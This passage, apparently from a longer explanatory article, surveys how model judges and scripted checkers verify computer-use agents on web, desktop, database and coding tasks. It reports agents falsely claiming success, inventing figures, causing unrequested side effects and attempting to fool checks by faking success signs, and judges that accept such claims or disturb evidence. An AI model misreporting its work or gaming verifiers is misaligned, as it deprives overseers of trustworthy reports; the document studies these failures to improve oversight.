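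| What the judge saw of the final page | Precision | Successful attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |

The screenshot improved precision most, and the tree helped the judge recognize successes. A judge given both had lower precision than one given only the screenshot and recognized fewer successes than one given only the tree, perhaps because the extra material distracted the model. More worryingly, the judge in the first row, which saw nothing of the final page, did nearly as well as the others, so all four must have relied heavily on what the agent had done and written.

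That reliance explains several of the errors. In one task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but described it in its reasoning as the right one, and the judge agreed. In another task, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. A third agent was supposed to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box but only put it in the cart, and the judge described the cereal as purchased.

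Newer judges make better use of the page, but they can't recover what the trajectory leaves out. When Sun and colleagues added trees to the screenshots of WebArena trajectories, their judge could decide more cases, but its overall accuracy stayed the same. In the reported results, the judge could not decide 23% of the trajectories from the evidence, so it fell back on a verdict it had formed before examining them closely. Judges that can operate the environment can also look for evidence outside the trajectory.

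### Whether to believe the final answer

WebVoyager is a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. Its judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the agent's actions. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates of nearly 90% on it. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) then had people label six agents' attempts at 300 tasks on 136 websites. The best agent, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61% of the tasks, and four of the six completed about 30%.

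Some of the difference arose because WebVoyager's tasks were easier. A crude agent that ran one Google search and opened a result could do 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% of the new tasks. But the judge was also too generous. Agents often claimed in their final answers to have met conditions that they had not, and the judge tended to accept these claims.

Xue and colleagues therefore built WebJudge, which ignores the final answer and works in three steps:

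1. From the task description, a model lists the key points that an attempt must satisfy, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. Only screenshots above a cutoff go on to the next step.
3. The model decides whether the attempt succeeded, using the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions.

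With the same model, o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time and WebVoyager's judge 78.7%. A third judge, which looked only at the last screenshot, agreed 79.5%of the time. WebJudge's advantage was greatest on long trajectories. Operator's trajectories could exceed 100 screenshots, too many for a model to examine at once, and the last screenshot often didn't show the filters the agent had set earlier.

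WebJudge also exceeded 70% precision on AgentRewardBench, reaching 82.0%. But it was stricter than the experts, putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on WebArena at 33%, compared with their 55%.

Models from late 2026 show the same pattern. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) gave four judges based on large commercial models the text of 292 AgentRewardBench trajectories, without screenshots. Their precision ranged from 77% to 89%, but they passed only 35% to 65% of the successful attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest precision, 89.3%, and passed 54.3% of the successes. The judges ranked attempts well, with AUCs of 87% to 93%, so a lower cutoff would have passed more of the successes, but also more of the failures. All four were poor at spotting side effects, although only 19 trajectories had any.

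Ignoring the final answer has a drawback too. If the user asked for information, a judge that never reads the answer can't tell whether the agent gave them what it found.

### How the Universal Verifier reaches a verdict

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues describe, checks the final answer against the screenshots. In one of their examples, the agent must find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon.

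A model first writes a rubric from the task description alone. For the face wash, the rubric has three criteria: identify the product, find it on Amazon, and continue the purchase until the agent needs the user's permission. In early versions, a single call to the model wrote the rubric and scored the attempt, and the model tended to write criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done. A second call now does the scoring.

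The rubric must also not include requirements that the user didn't set. One user wanted a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers. An early rubric also required ticket prices and web links, and the agent's attempt failed with 5 out of 9. Without those criteria, it passed with 5 out of 6. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. If the user asks what a window seat costs on a direct flight and no direct flight exists, the verifier drops the criterion about the price.

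Next, a model scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the top few for each criterion. In the face-wash trajectory, the most relevant screenshots for identifying the product came in the middle, and the most relevant one for the purchase came last. WebJudge selects screenshots once for the whole task, so those about one requirement can displace those about another.

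The verifier then scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's actions and text and then with the screenshots. If the two conflict, the verifier goes by the screenshots. Scoring twice is meant to expose invented claims, which a model might otherwise overlook because it can fill the gaps from the screenshots. In the face-wash task, this method caught the agent misspelling the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". In a more serious case, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the page it had opened gave 2.8%.

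Missing evidence requires more judgment. One agent was asked for the highest-ranked ice hockey team in the Western Conference but looked at only one of the conference's two divisions, which the verifier counts as a failure. But if an agent has searched a company's whole website and found no way to book, the verifier accepts its report that online booking is unavailable.

After scoring the rubric, the verifier searches the trajectory for side effects, because no rubric can list everything an agent might do wrong. In one task, the user only wanted to compare shipping costs for a car part, but the agent also put the part in the cart. This search is like checking whether an agent wrongly cancelled the customer's return flight, except that the verifier can find only side effects that left a trace in the trajectory.

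Finally, the verifier gives two verdicts. The process score is the points the agent earned divided by the points available on the criteria that apply. The outcome is a pass or fail on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome, because the user doesn't have the product. A developer improving the agent needs to know the difference.

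### How often it is wrong

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench. Experts on their team labelled the 140 trajectories in its internal set, and outside annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled the 106 in the other set. Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, produced all the trajectories. The table shows errors in judging the outcome.

| Verifier and model | Internal: false acceptance | Internal: false rejection | Browserbase: false acceptance | Browserbase: false rejection |
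|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier rarely passes a wrong attempt, but it rejects nearly a third of the correct ones. Because Fara-7B succeeded on only about one in six of the Browserbase tasks, about 60% of the attempts the verifier passed there were correct, compared with about 30% for WebJudge with o4-mini and about 22% for WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o.

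The internal results are probably too favorable, because the verifier's designer improved it using the same 140 trajectories used to test it. The agent was also much weaker than the model judging it, so the results show that a strong model can check a weak one's work from screenshots, but not that checking is easier than doing for models of equal ability.

Giving the older judges a newer model made them stricter but not much better at telling successes from failures. Rosset and colleagues measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

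κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge improved from 0.31 to 0.43 on the internal set, while WebJudge dropped from 0.44 to 0.33. On the Browserbase set, both improved, to 0.36 and 0.31 respectively. The Universal Verifier scored 0.64 on the internal set and 0.58 on the Browserbase set.

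Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its design, but their other tests support this only in part. When both used GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier made fewer errors of both kinds on the internal set than WebVoyager's judge, and it likewise beat WebJudge when both used o4-mini. But with GPT-4o it still passed 36% of the wrong attempts, so the near-zero rate requires both the design and a recent model.

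Results from phone tasks are a further reason to be cautious about attributing a judge's accuracy to its complexity. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges, each with five models, on 931 trajectories. A simple judge that received the actions and 48 evenly spaced screenshots was the most accurate with three of the models and within 1.2 percentage points of the best with the other two. Two of the more elaborate judges did badly. Among the other four judges, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy, while the judge's design explained only 11%.

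The model also affected which errors the judges made. Wang, Gu and colleagues examined the trajectories that at least four of the five judges from earlier benchmarks got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 errors were false rejections, often because the judges relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were false acceptances, mostly of attempts that were incomplete or ignored a condition such as "nearest". The study doesn't refute the claim about design, because it did not include the Universal Verifier and its phone tasks may be simpler to judge.

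### People disagree, and change their minds

A judge's measured error rates depend on the accuracy of the labels it is compared with. Two annotators agreed on 89.3% of the WebArena trajectories, 88.4% of the phone trajectories, and only 79.6% of the Browserbase trajectories. For some tasks, people can disagree about whether the result is satisfactory, such as when a user asks for a table through one booking site and the agent reserves it through another.

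Human annotators also overlook details. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench trajectories that the original annotators had labelled successful, and judged 8 to be failures. In one of the 8, the user had asked for the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent had opened an item pictured with a phone screenshot.

The Browserbase annotators judged each trajectory twice. They first saw the task, the trajectory and the verifier's rubric without scores. They then read the verifier's verdict and reasons and said whether they agreed. This changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%). Of these, 31 changed from success to failure and two from failure to success, all matching the verifier's verdict. The other one moved away from it.

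One annotator's comments suggest that many of these changes corrected real oversights. One agent was looking for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. Because it had set the right filters, the annotator assumed its result was right, but the list showed a cheaper car. Another agent found the names of Brooklyn's neighborhood maps but never gave them to the user. Once the verifier had pointed out these faults, a person could confirm them by looking at one screenshot or rereading the answer, much as Christiano expected.

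A third case is less clear. An agent listed the services at several UPS locations, but the pages it had visited contained no evidence for the list. The annotator first accepted the list because UPS locations usually offer such services, then changed the verdict after reading the verifier's reasons. The annotator had adopted the verifier's standard of evidence rather than noticed a missed fact, and the list may well have been true.

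It is hard to say how much of the change was simple deference. Nearly every change moved towards the verifier's verdict, which would happen if the annotators deferred to it or if it was usually right. They did not always defer, since the reported error rates imply that they at first passed about 18 of the 106 attempts the verifier had failed, and still passed about 6 after reading its reasons. A better test would include some wrong verdicts with plausible reasons, which this study did not have, to see how often people accepted those too.

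When annotators first labeled the tasks blind, the verifier agreed with them less (a kappa of 0.39) than they agreed with each other (0.57). Rosset and colleagues report that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, with a kappa of 0.58 compared with 0.53 to 0.57, but the 0.58 uses the labels that annotators gave after reading the verifier's reasons. The Browserbase columns in the table of error rates also use these later labels.

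Against the blind labels, the verifier's false acceptance rate was 5%, but its false rejection rate was 62%. The false acceptance rate is therefore low with either set of labels. The verifier wrongly fails a third of the good attempts if the annotators were right to change their labels, but nearly two thirds if they were persuaded to change correct ones.

### The work behind the verdict

Running the Universal Verifier takes no human effort. For a typical trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria, it makes 65 calls to a model, most of them in parallel. An expert spent three weeks and 32 rounds of changes building it, which produced about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions for the model. Other experts labeled the trajectories used to test whether each change helped. Unlike the judges in *Mind2Web 2*, it can judge new web tasks without further design work.

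Rosset and colleagues also tried to automate the design. They removed all the instructions, kept the code, and gave the general principles to a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. In about a day, the agent's version reached a kappa of around 0.55, compared with 0.7 for the expert's. Starting from the expert's finished version, the agent made further improvements, but some of the apparent gains were luck, since kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with identical instructions.

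The expert's biggest improvements came from general decisions about what should count as failure. The verifier had been failing attempts over trivial points, such as an unsupported remark that most courses on Coursera can be followed for free, so the expert added a rule to separate minor faults from ones that defeat the purpose of the task. The coding agent, when it started without the expert's instructions, mostly adjusted cutoffs and reworded criteria to fix individual cases.

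## Desktop and database tasks: when the record does not show the result

A website usually confirms what a user has just done, but desktop programs and databases often don't. An agent can save a file in the wrong format, change a setting or overwrite a row in a table without any visible change on the screen. A judge may have to inspect the file, setting or table directly to find out what happened.

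### A switch that no screenshot shows

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop. A user asks the agent to turn on "Do Not Disturb" to stop notifications. The agent opens the notification panel, where the switch is off, and clicks on it. The next screenshot shows only the desktop, because the panel has closed. The agent reports success, but the click may have missed the switch.

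Cui and colleagues gave this attempt to VAGEN, their interacting judge. It looked through the screenshots and found nothing decisive. On the live desktop, a notification about software updates was still visible, which was suspicious but not proof. The judge first opened the wrong menu, then found the right panel and saw that the switch was off. It ran several commands to make sure, then marked the attempt as failed.

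The agent had declared success at its fifth step, while the judge took at least ten. Most of the judge's work was finding the panel, which the agent also had to find. Once the judge had found it, one more click would have completed the user's task.

This example illustrates *partial observability*, where the evidence a verifier receives is not enough to determine the state of the environment. Suppose 100 attempts leave identical screenshots and the same closing message, and the switch is really on in 70 of them. A judge that sees only this evidence will, on average, pass the same share of good attempts as bad ones, so the generator-verifier gap is zero. The judge does best by passing all 100 and being wrong about 30. A more capable model might estimate the 70% more accurately, but it still couldn't tell which 70 attempts had succeeded.

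The agent can also supply the missing evidence. If it had reopened the panel before finishing, the last screenshot would have shown the result, much as a transaction number would show whether the airline issued a refund.

### Looking only when necessary

Operating the computer is slow, so VAGEN tries cheaper evidence first. Another model summarizes the trajectory, keeping what the agent saw and did but leaving out its plans, which may be mistaken. The judge then works in up to three stages:

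1. It reads the summary and looks at the last screenshot. If these clearly show success or failure, it stops.
2. If they don't, it calls up earlier screenshots from steps that look relevant.
3. If the question is still open, it inspects the computer with commands, short programs, or the mouse and keyboard.

Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 OSWorld tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and judge. Two people rechecked the attempts that the benchmark's scripts had marked as failures. Against the corrected labels, VAGEN was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the best judge that saw only the trajectory, which also ran on Sonnet 4.5. The reported figures imply that interaction cut the false acceptance rate from about 24% to 11% and the false rejection rate from about 10% to 5%.

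VAGEN's accuracy depended more on the mouse and keyboard than on commands and programs. Measured against the benchmark's scripts, its accuracy was 83.1% with both, 82.0% without commands and programs, 79.4% without the mouse and keyboard, and 78.5% without any way to interact.

Cui and colleagues also use the 83.1% to argue that these tasks are easier to verify than to solve, because Sonnet 4.5 completed only 55.9% of them as an agent. It also took an average of 17 steps to judge an attempt and 28 to make one. But a judge that passed every attempt would be right 55.9% of the time, so, as with the web judges, the difference between the judge's pass rates on correct and wrong attempts gives a fairer comparison. That difference is about 63 points by the scripts' labels, against 56% of tasks completed, and about 84 points by the corrected labels, against 65%. By this measure, judging was still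 easier than doing for the same model, but by 7 to 19 points instead of 27.

### Judges that can look and still get it wrong

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without tools on a wider range of work. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 labelled trajectories across search, data and desktop work. The search tasks require long lists or answers that take several steps to find. The data tasks involve organizing files or changing a Postgres database, and the desktop tasks involve editing presentations, documents and spreadsheets. For the data and desktop tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions on a fresh machine so that the judge could inspect the result.

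They scored judges by F1, which combines precision with recall. Recall is the share of correct attempts that the judge passes, or 1 minus the false rejection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect judge has an F1 of 1, but a useless judge can still score well above 0. A judge that passes every attempt has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of attempts that are correct, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). If half the attempts are correct, that is 0.67. The table includes this baseline, calculated from the error rates that Shi and colleagues report.

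| Task | Passing everything | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: long lists | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Search: several steps | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Files | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Databases | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Presentations | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
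| Documents | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Spreadsheets | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Tools raised the average F1 of both models by 0.13, but GPT-5 mini's 0.72 is still only 0.05 above the score for passing everything. F1 understates how well the judges do because, unlike the difference in pass rates, it gives no credit for rejecting bad work. With tools, GPT-5 mini's difference in pass rates rose from 6–28 points to 44–67 on desktop tasks, but only from 23–28 to 35–41 on search and data tasks. Database trajectories already contain the agent's commands and their output, which may be why looking at the database added so little.

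Even with access to every file and table, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 49% of the failed file attempts and 57% of the failed database attempts as successful. On file tasks, few of its errors came from failing to look at the evidence. Shi and colleagues found that it had misread what its tools returned in about 56% of its file-task errors and reasoned badly from correct evidence in about 37%.

In one case, the task was to move all files with duplicate content into a folder. The agent moved only one file from each pair. The judge found all seven pairs and considered whether "all" included both copies, but decided that the agent's reading was "defensible". The benchmark's script required both copies to move. In another case, the agent had to fix a bug in a neural network, where one layer expected the wrong number of inputs. The agent changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file and traced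 the effects of that line, but never examined the faulty layer. The judge would have had to find the bug itself to reject the fix with good reason.

Shi and colleagues also found that allowing the judges more rounds of interaction helped, especially when the original limit was low. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.72 at low effort, 0.76 at medium and 0.74 at high, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did equally well with its reasoning mode on or off. Screenshots were the best input for documents, while spreadsheets required both screenshots and the accessibility tree.

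Four other models tried three of the task types, and tools improved 11 of the 12 scores. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose F1 on file tasks fell from 0.70 to 0.63. A strong model can partly make up for not having tools: Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.75 without them, more than GPT-5 mini with them. Some of these comparisons are uncertain because there were only 24 document and 42 presentation trajectories.

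### Knowing what to look for

A judge that has to choose between pass and fail may guess when it should look. The judge in *Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* (2026) can also answer "uncertain". The system is called VeriCUA, like the web judge described earlier, but is a separate one. It works as a loop:

1. The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five conditions for success and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved.
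2. If every condition is satisfied, the attempt passes. If any is violated, it fails. Otherwise the verdict is "uncertain".
3. A second agent, the Probe, receives the unresolved conditions and has up to 15 steps to inspect the computer. It returns what it found, with screenshots.
4. The judge updates the conditions and decides, or sends the Probe out once more.

The developers trained the judge to decide when looking is worthwhile. It earned 1 point for a correct verdict without the Probe and 0.7 for a correct one with it. A wrong verdict cost 0.7 points without the Probe and 0.3 with it, and failing to reach a verdict cost 1 point. Let c₀ be the judge's chance of being right if it answers now, and c₁ its chance after the Probe has looked. Answering now earns 1.7c₀ − 0.7 points on average, and sending the Probe earns c₁ − 0.3. The judge should therefore send the Probe if

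c₀ < (c₁ + 0.4) / 1.7.

If the Probe's evidence would make it right 90% of the time, it should look whenever it is less than about 76% sure.

The table shows how often three versions of the judge agreed with the benchmarks' own scripts on 414 desktop, 100 phone and 100 web trajectories.

| Judge | Desktop | Phone | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no special training | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| Small model (4 billion parameters), no special training | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
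| The same small model, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% |

On desktop tasks, the trained judge reached 74.1% without the Probe and 82.0% with up to two rounds of it, with most of the gain coming from the first round. It only matched GPT-5.4 on these tasks, but its Probe processed less than half as much text and images. Every judge did poorly on web tasks, so being able to look at a live page does not guarantee a reliable verdict.

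Much of the saving came from better questions. In one task, the agent had to add speaking notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 had the Probe compare the slides with the notes one by one, and the Probe ran out of steps while still scrolling. The trained judge had the Probe look for a slide without notes, and it found one, which was enough to fail the attempt. This shortcut works only if the agent left something out, because the judge would still have to see every slide to pass a complete presentation.

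In another task, the agent had to disable a presentation feature called the Presenter Console. One judge stated only this condition, and the Probe searched for nine steps without finding anything. The trained judge added that the setting was under "Tools" and then "Options", and the Probe confirmed it in two steps. If the person who asked for the change doesn't know where the setting is, checking it requires some of the knowledge they were relying on the agent for.

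### Reading a program's state directly

A verifier can avoid the menus if it has *privileged access*, meaning it can read a program's state in ways the agent cannot. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs. Each program has a checker that reads its state through the most reliable route available, such as a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or the saved file. Tasks have about seven checks on average. The agents have to work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. The best one, GPT-5.4, fully completed 68.3% of the tasks and took about five minutes per task.

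People judged 120 of the attempts. The checkers agreed with them on 113, and a model that could call up any screenshot agreed on 95. The model tended to miss errors that are tiny on the screen. One example is two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells, an error that a program reading the cells always detects.

The checkers needed many repairs to become this reliable. In 450 trial runs, Wei and colleagues found 76 cases in which the checker was at fault, and an automatic procedure fixed 68 of them. Before these repairs, the checkers had agreed with people on about 85% of the 120 attempts, only six points more often than the model did. The comparison also covers only tasks that suit a checker, because the researchers left out 17 that code could not fully check. A program can confirm, for example, that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but it cannot always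 confirm that the arrow appears to connect them.

In *CUA-SWE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the verifier privileged access in tasks where an agent repairs a program that it can also run and operate. In some game tasks, the agent sees only the board on the screen, while the verifier reads the positions from the game's memory. To ensure that a verifier is strict enough, they require it to reject the original faulty program and several plausible but wrong repairs, and to accept a known correct one. For instance, clearing a date field should remove the chosen date, but typing an invalid date should leave it unchanged, so the verifier must reject a repair that removes the date in both cases.

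The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 59.9% of these tasks on average across web, game, server and mobile software. When it could read and run the code but not see or operate the program's interface, its average fell to 11.3%, because many tasks depend on information that appears only on the screen. Access therefore affects how hard a task is to do as well as how hard it is to check.

How much privileged access helps the verifier depends on what access the agent has. On Ubuntu, one short command reads the "Do Not Disturb" setting and another changes it. If the verifier has a terminal and the agent has only a mouse, checking is much easier than doing, but if both have a terminal, there is almost no difference. Checking is more likely to remain easier when the hard part is deciding what to do. An agent repairing one of the mobile apps in *CUA-SWE* had to work out 23 connections between gears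 from a drawing, while the verifier's author already had a correct repair to base the tests on.

Privileged access also doesn't help if the rule is wrong. OSWorld's scripts can read the files an agent leaves behind, but they rejected about one in seven of the attempts that Cui and colleagues' reviewers considered correct, 34 in all. One task was to identify a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The script rejected the agent's choice, "Mount Huashan.jpg", although it accepted "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Mount Hua.jpg".

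### What the final state leaves out

The state of an environment does not always show what an agent did to it. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tested judges that checked for damage done by agents. One that saw only the final state missed a deletion because it could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. In another case, the effect of the agent's action had not yet appeared when the judge checked. A refund that takes three days to arrive would cause the same problem.

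The trajectory would have revealed the deletion, since it contained the command. Comparing the files with a copy made before the attempt would also have revealed it. If an airline keeps such a copy of its database, a script can list every booking that changed, including a canceled return flight that nobody thought to test for. This comparison replaces an open-ended search for side effects, but it misses anything that happened outside the database.

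Giving a judge the agent's trajectory as well as access to the state can make it investigate less. On 150 desktop attempts, the judge of Setia and colleagues made an average of 24 tool calls when it had only the state, and 13 when it also had the trajectory. Some of the missing calls were probably unnecessary because the trajectory already contained the answer. But in at least one case, the judge found damage when it had only the state and missed it when it also had the trajectory.

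Judges did better with both the state and the trajectory when they only had to decide whether the agent had completed the task. Agreement with people rose from 83% with the state alone to 87% with both for one judge, and from 76% to 84% for another. Judges that read the trajectory and a description of the final screen, without inspecting the computer, reached 83% and 85%. The judges did not all see the same attempts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the results give no reason to discard the trajectory.

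### The costs of an interacting judge

To inspect a program, a judge must be able to use it. VAGEN was right 92.9% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5. VeriCUA reports that VAGEN with a model of only 4 billion parameters agreed with the scripts on 65.3% of VeriCUA's desktop trajectories. The same small model reached 71.5% by looking at the recorded screenshots and taking a majority of four verdicts. The two VAGEN results come from different trajectories and labels, so they are only roughly comparable, but interaction doesn't make up for a judge's poor computer use.

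However, the necessary skills can be split between two models. When the trained judge decided what to inspect, agreement stayed at about 82% whether the Probe had 35 billion parameters or 4 billion. The Probes were built for operating computers and had clear instructions. For a supervisor, a judge's skill at choosing what to inspect may therefore matter more than its skill at operating a computer.

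The judge can also change the evidence by inspecting it. Opening an unread email marks it as read, and closing a document can discard edits that the agent hadn't saved. The Probe is told not to modify anything, while VAGEN is normally told only to prefer low-risk checks, such as reading a file. A model can disobey its instructions, so Cui and colleagues recommend running the judge in an isolated environment with limited permissions. They also had the judge check the same computer several times in a row and took a majority vote. For these checks, they told the judge not to change anything and used a second model to help enforce the rule. The vote was only slightly less accurate without the rule, so the judge seldom destroyed important evidence in these tests.

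The usual protection is to give each judge its own copy of the computer, but copies take up a lot of storage and are slow to restore. Repeating the agent's actions on a fresh machine may not lead to the same state, because a window can open late or a click can miss. The VeriCUA tests therefore used only trajectories that gave the same result in six repetitions. Shi and colleagues also dropped desktop tasks with unstable results. The accuracy figures for these judges therefore come from tasks that researchers could repeat reliably, which excludes much of what people would ask an agent to do with their own accounts.

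If an agent has sent an email, for example, the judge can open the "Sent" folder and check the text and the address. It can't see whether the message reached the recipient's inbox, and it can't replay the attempt without sending a second email. Restoring an earlier copy of the computer would remove the message from the folder, but the recipient would still have it.

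## Having a model write the check: tool-use, database and coding tasks

Once written, a script that reads the environment state can check any number of attempts with almost no further work. But most new tasks come without one, and writing one by hand takes time. A model could write the script instead, before any agent has attempted the task. The model then has to allow for every acceptable way of doing the task, whereas an agent has to find only one.

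### Passing every correct attempt

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, gave 19 models this job on 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks. The model received the same instruction and environment as an agent that had to do the task. It then wrote a check, meaning a program that returns pass or fail for any attempt. There were three types of task:

- In 95 tool-call tasks, the check looks at which functions the agent called and with which arguments.
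- In 80 state tasks, such as serving a bank customer, success depends largely on what the agent's actions did to a database or a set of simulated apps.
- In 47 code tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the check receives a patch and a copy of the project.

The researchers ran the finished checks on 4,993 attempts that the models had not seen. The 1,566 correct attempts consisted of a reference solution for each task and variants that differed in format, route or implementation. The other 3,427 were wrong. Most left something out, contained a small error or broke something else, and 798 were attempts to fool the check, for example by faking a sign of success.

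The score for a model is

score = acceptance + rejection − 100,

where acceptance is the percentage of correct attempts that its checks pass and rejection is the percentage of wrong attempts that they fail, both averaged over tasks. A perfect model scores 100. Checks that pass everything or fail everything score 0, and a check that crashes gets no credit. Apart from such missing verdicts, the score equals the difference in pass rates used earlier to compare judging with doing.

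GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini lowest, at 10.6. Every model's checks were better at rejecting wrong attempts (79.2% to 96.3%) than at accepting correct ones (21.1% to 70.2%). If half of all attempts were correct, about 93% of the attempts that GPT-6 Astra's checks passed would be correct, but so would about a quarter of those they failed.

| Task type | Correct attempts accepted, average | Wrong attempts rejected, average | Best score |
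|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Code | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |
| State | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |

State tasks were probably hardest in part because the check received a record of the agent's actions, or the agent's code, instead of the final database. It had to replay the actions or run the code to determine what they had changed.

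All 19 models used the same agent program, Pi, and their scores depend heavily on that choice as well as on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 in Pi to 66.2 in Claude Code, the best result of any combination, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 in Pi to 26.2 in Codex.

### A check that forbade a harmless lookup

In one banking task, the agent has to submit a customer's card application and record a closure reason. It may use several tools, including one that looks up the customer's past disputes. GPT-6 Astra wrote a check meant to catch agents making unrelated changes. The check listed the tools an attempt could use and rejected any attempt that used another.

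The list left out the dispute lookup, which all nine correct attempts included. The check failed all nine because it classed the lookup as an "Unrelated or unsupported mutation", although the lookup only reads data. It never replayed the attempts to see whether the application had gone through.

Comparing the database before and after an attempt would have caught unrelated changes without restricting which tools the agent could use. A list of permitted tools is easier to write, but one omission can make the check reject good work. In a shop task, GPT-6 Astra's check used a list of keywords to identify a customer's three office items. The list omitted headphones, so the check counted only two items and again failed all nine correct attempts.

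Yin and colleagues traced the faults in 16 checks that GPT-6 Astra wrote for 12 tasks to conditions like these, which the tasks didn't require. They chose the cases to explain failures, so the sample doesn't show how common each mistake is.

### Why the models' own tests missed the errors

The models could test their checks by writing attempts of their own. For the banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote an attempt that was supposed to be correct, but it didn't use the dispute lookup either, so even a successful test would not have revealed the problem.

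The test failed because the check could not replay the attempt. GPT-6 Astra was allowed only 20 runs in the environment per task and had already used them all. It submitted the check anyway and acknowledged that it had not finished testing it. With eight of the 16 faulty checks, the model similarly never saw one of its own correct attempts pass.

The other eight checks passed their tests only because the model tested them with attempts that their mistaken conditions happened to allow. One check for a Django bug rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`, apparently to stop agents from tampering with the tests. Django also keeps ordinary code in files with that name, and all four correct patches changed one. The model's test patch changed only `query.py`. More test patches to `query.py` would not have exposed the mistake, and neither would wrong patches, since a check can reject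 a wrong patch for a bad reason.

More reasoning did not solve the problem. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra used all 20 runs on each of 77 of the 127 state and code tasks in Pi, compared with 4 tasks at low effort, but its overall score rose by only half a point. On 30 of the 32 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, it had no runs left by the time it first wrote the check.

### Checks that reject everything

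For the nine models that Yin and colleagues analyzed, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checks that rejected every attempt at their task, right or wrong. One mistaken condition can cause this because correct attempts at a task have so much in common. The benchmark probably exaggerates the effect, since many of its correct attempts are slight variations on the reference solution.

Checks that fail every attempt also make the models look better at catching errors than they are, because such checks reject 100% of wrong attempts. In one set of 222 checks by GPT-6 Astra, 75 failed every attempt. The full set accepted an average of 64% of correct attempts and rejected an average of 95% of wrong ones. The other 147 checks must therefore have accepted about 97% and rejected about 92%, for a score of about 89.

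A supervisor with one attempt known to be correct could use it to find nearly all of the useless checks, but producing that attempt means doing the task. Without a known correct attempt, a long series of failures could mean either that the check is broken or that the agent can't do the task.

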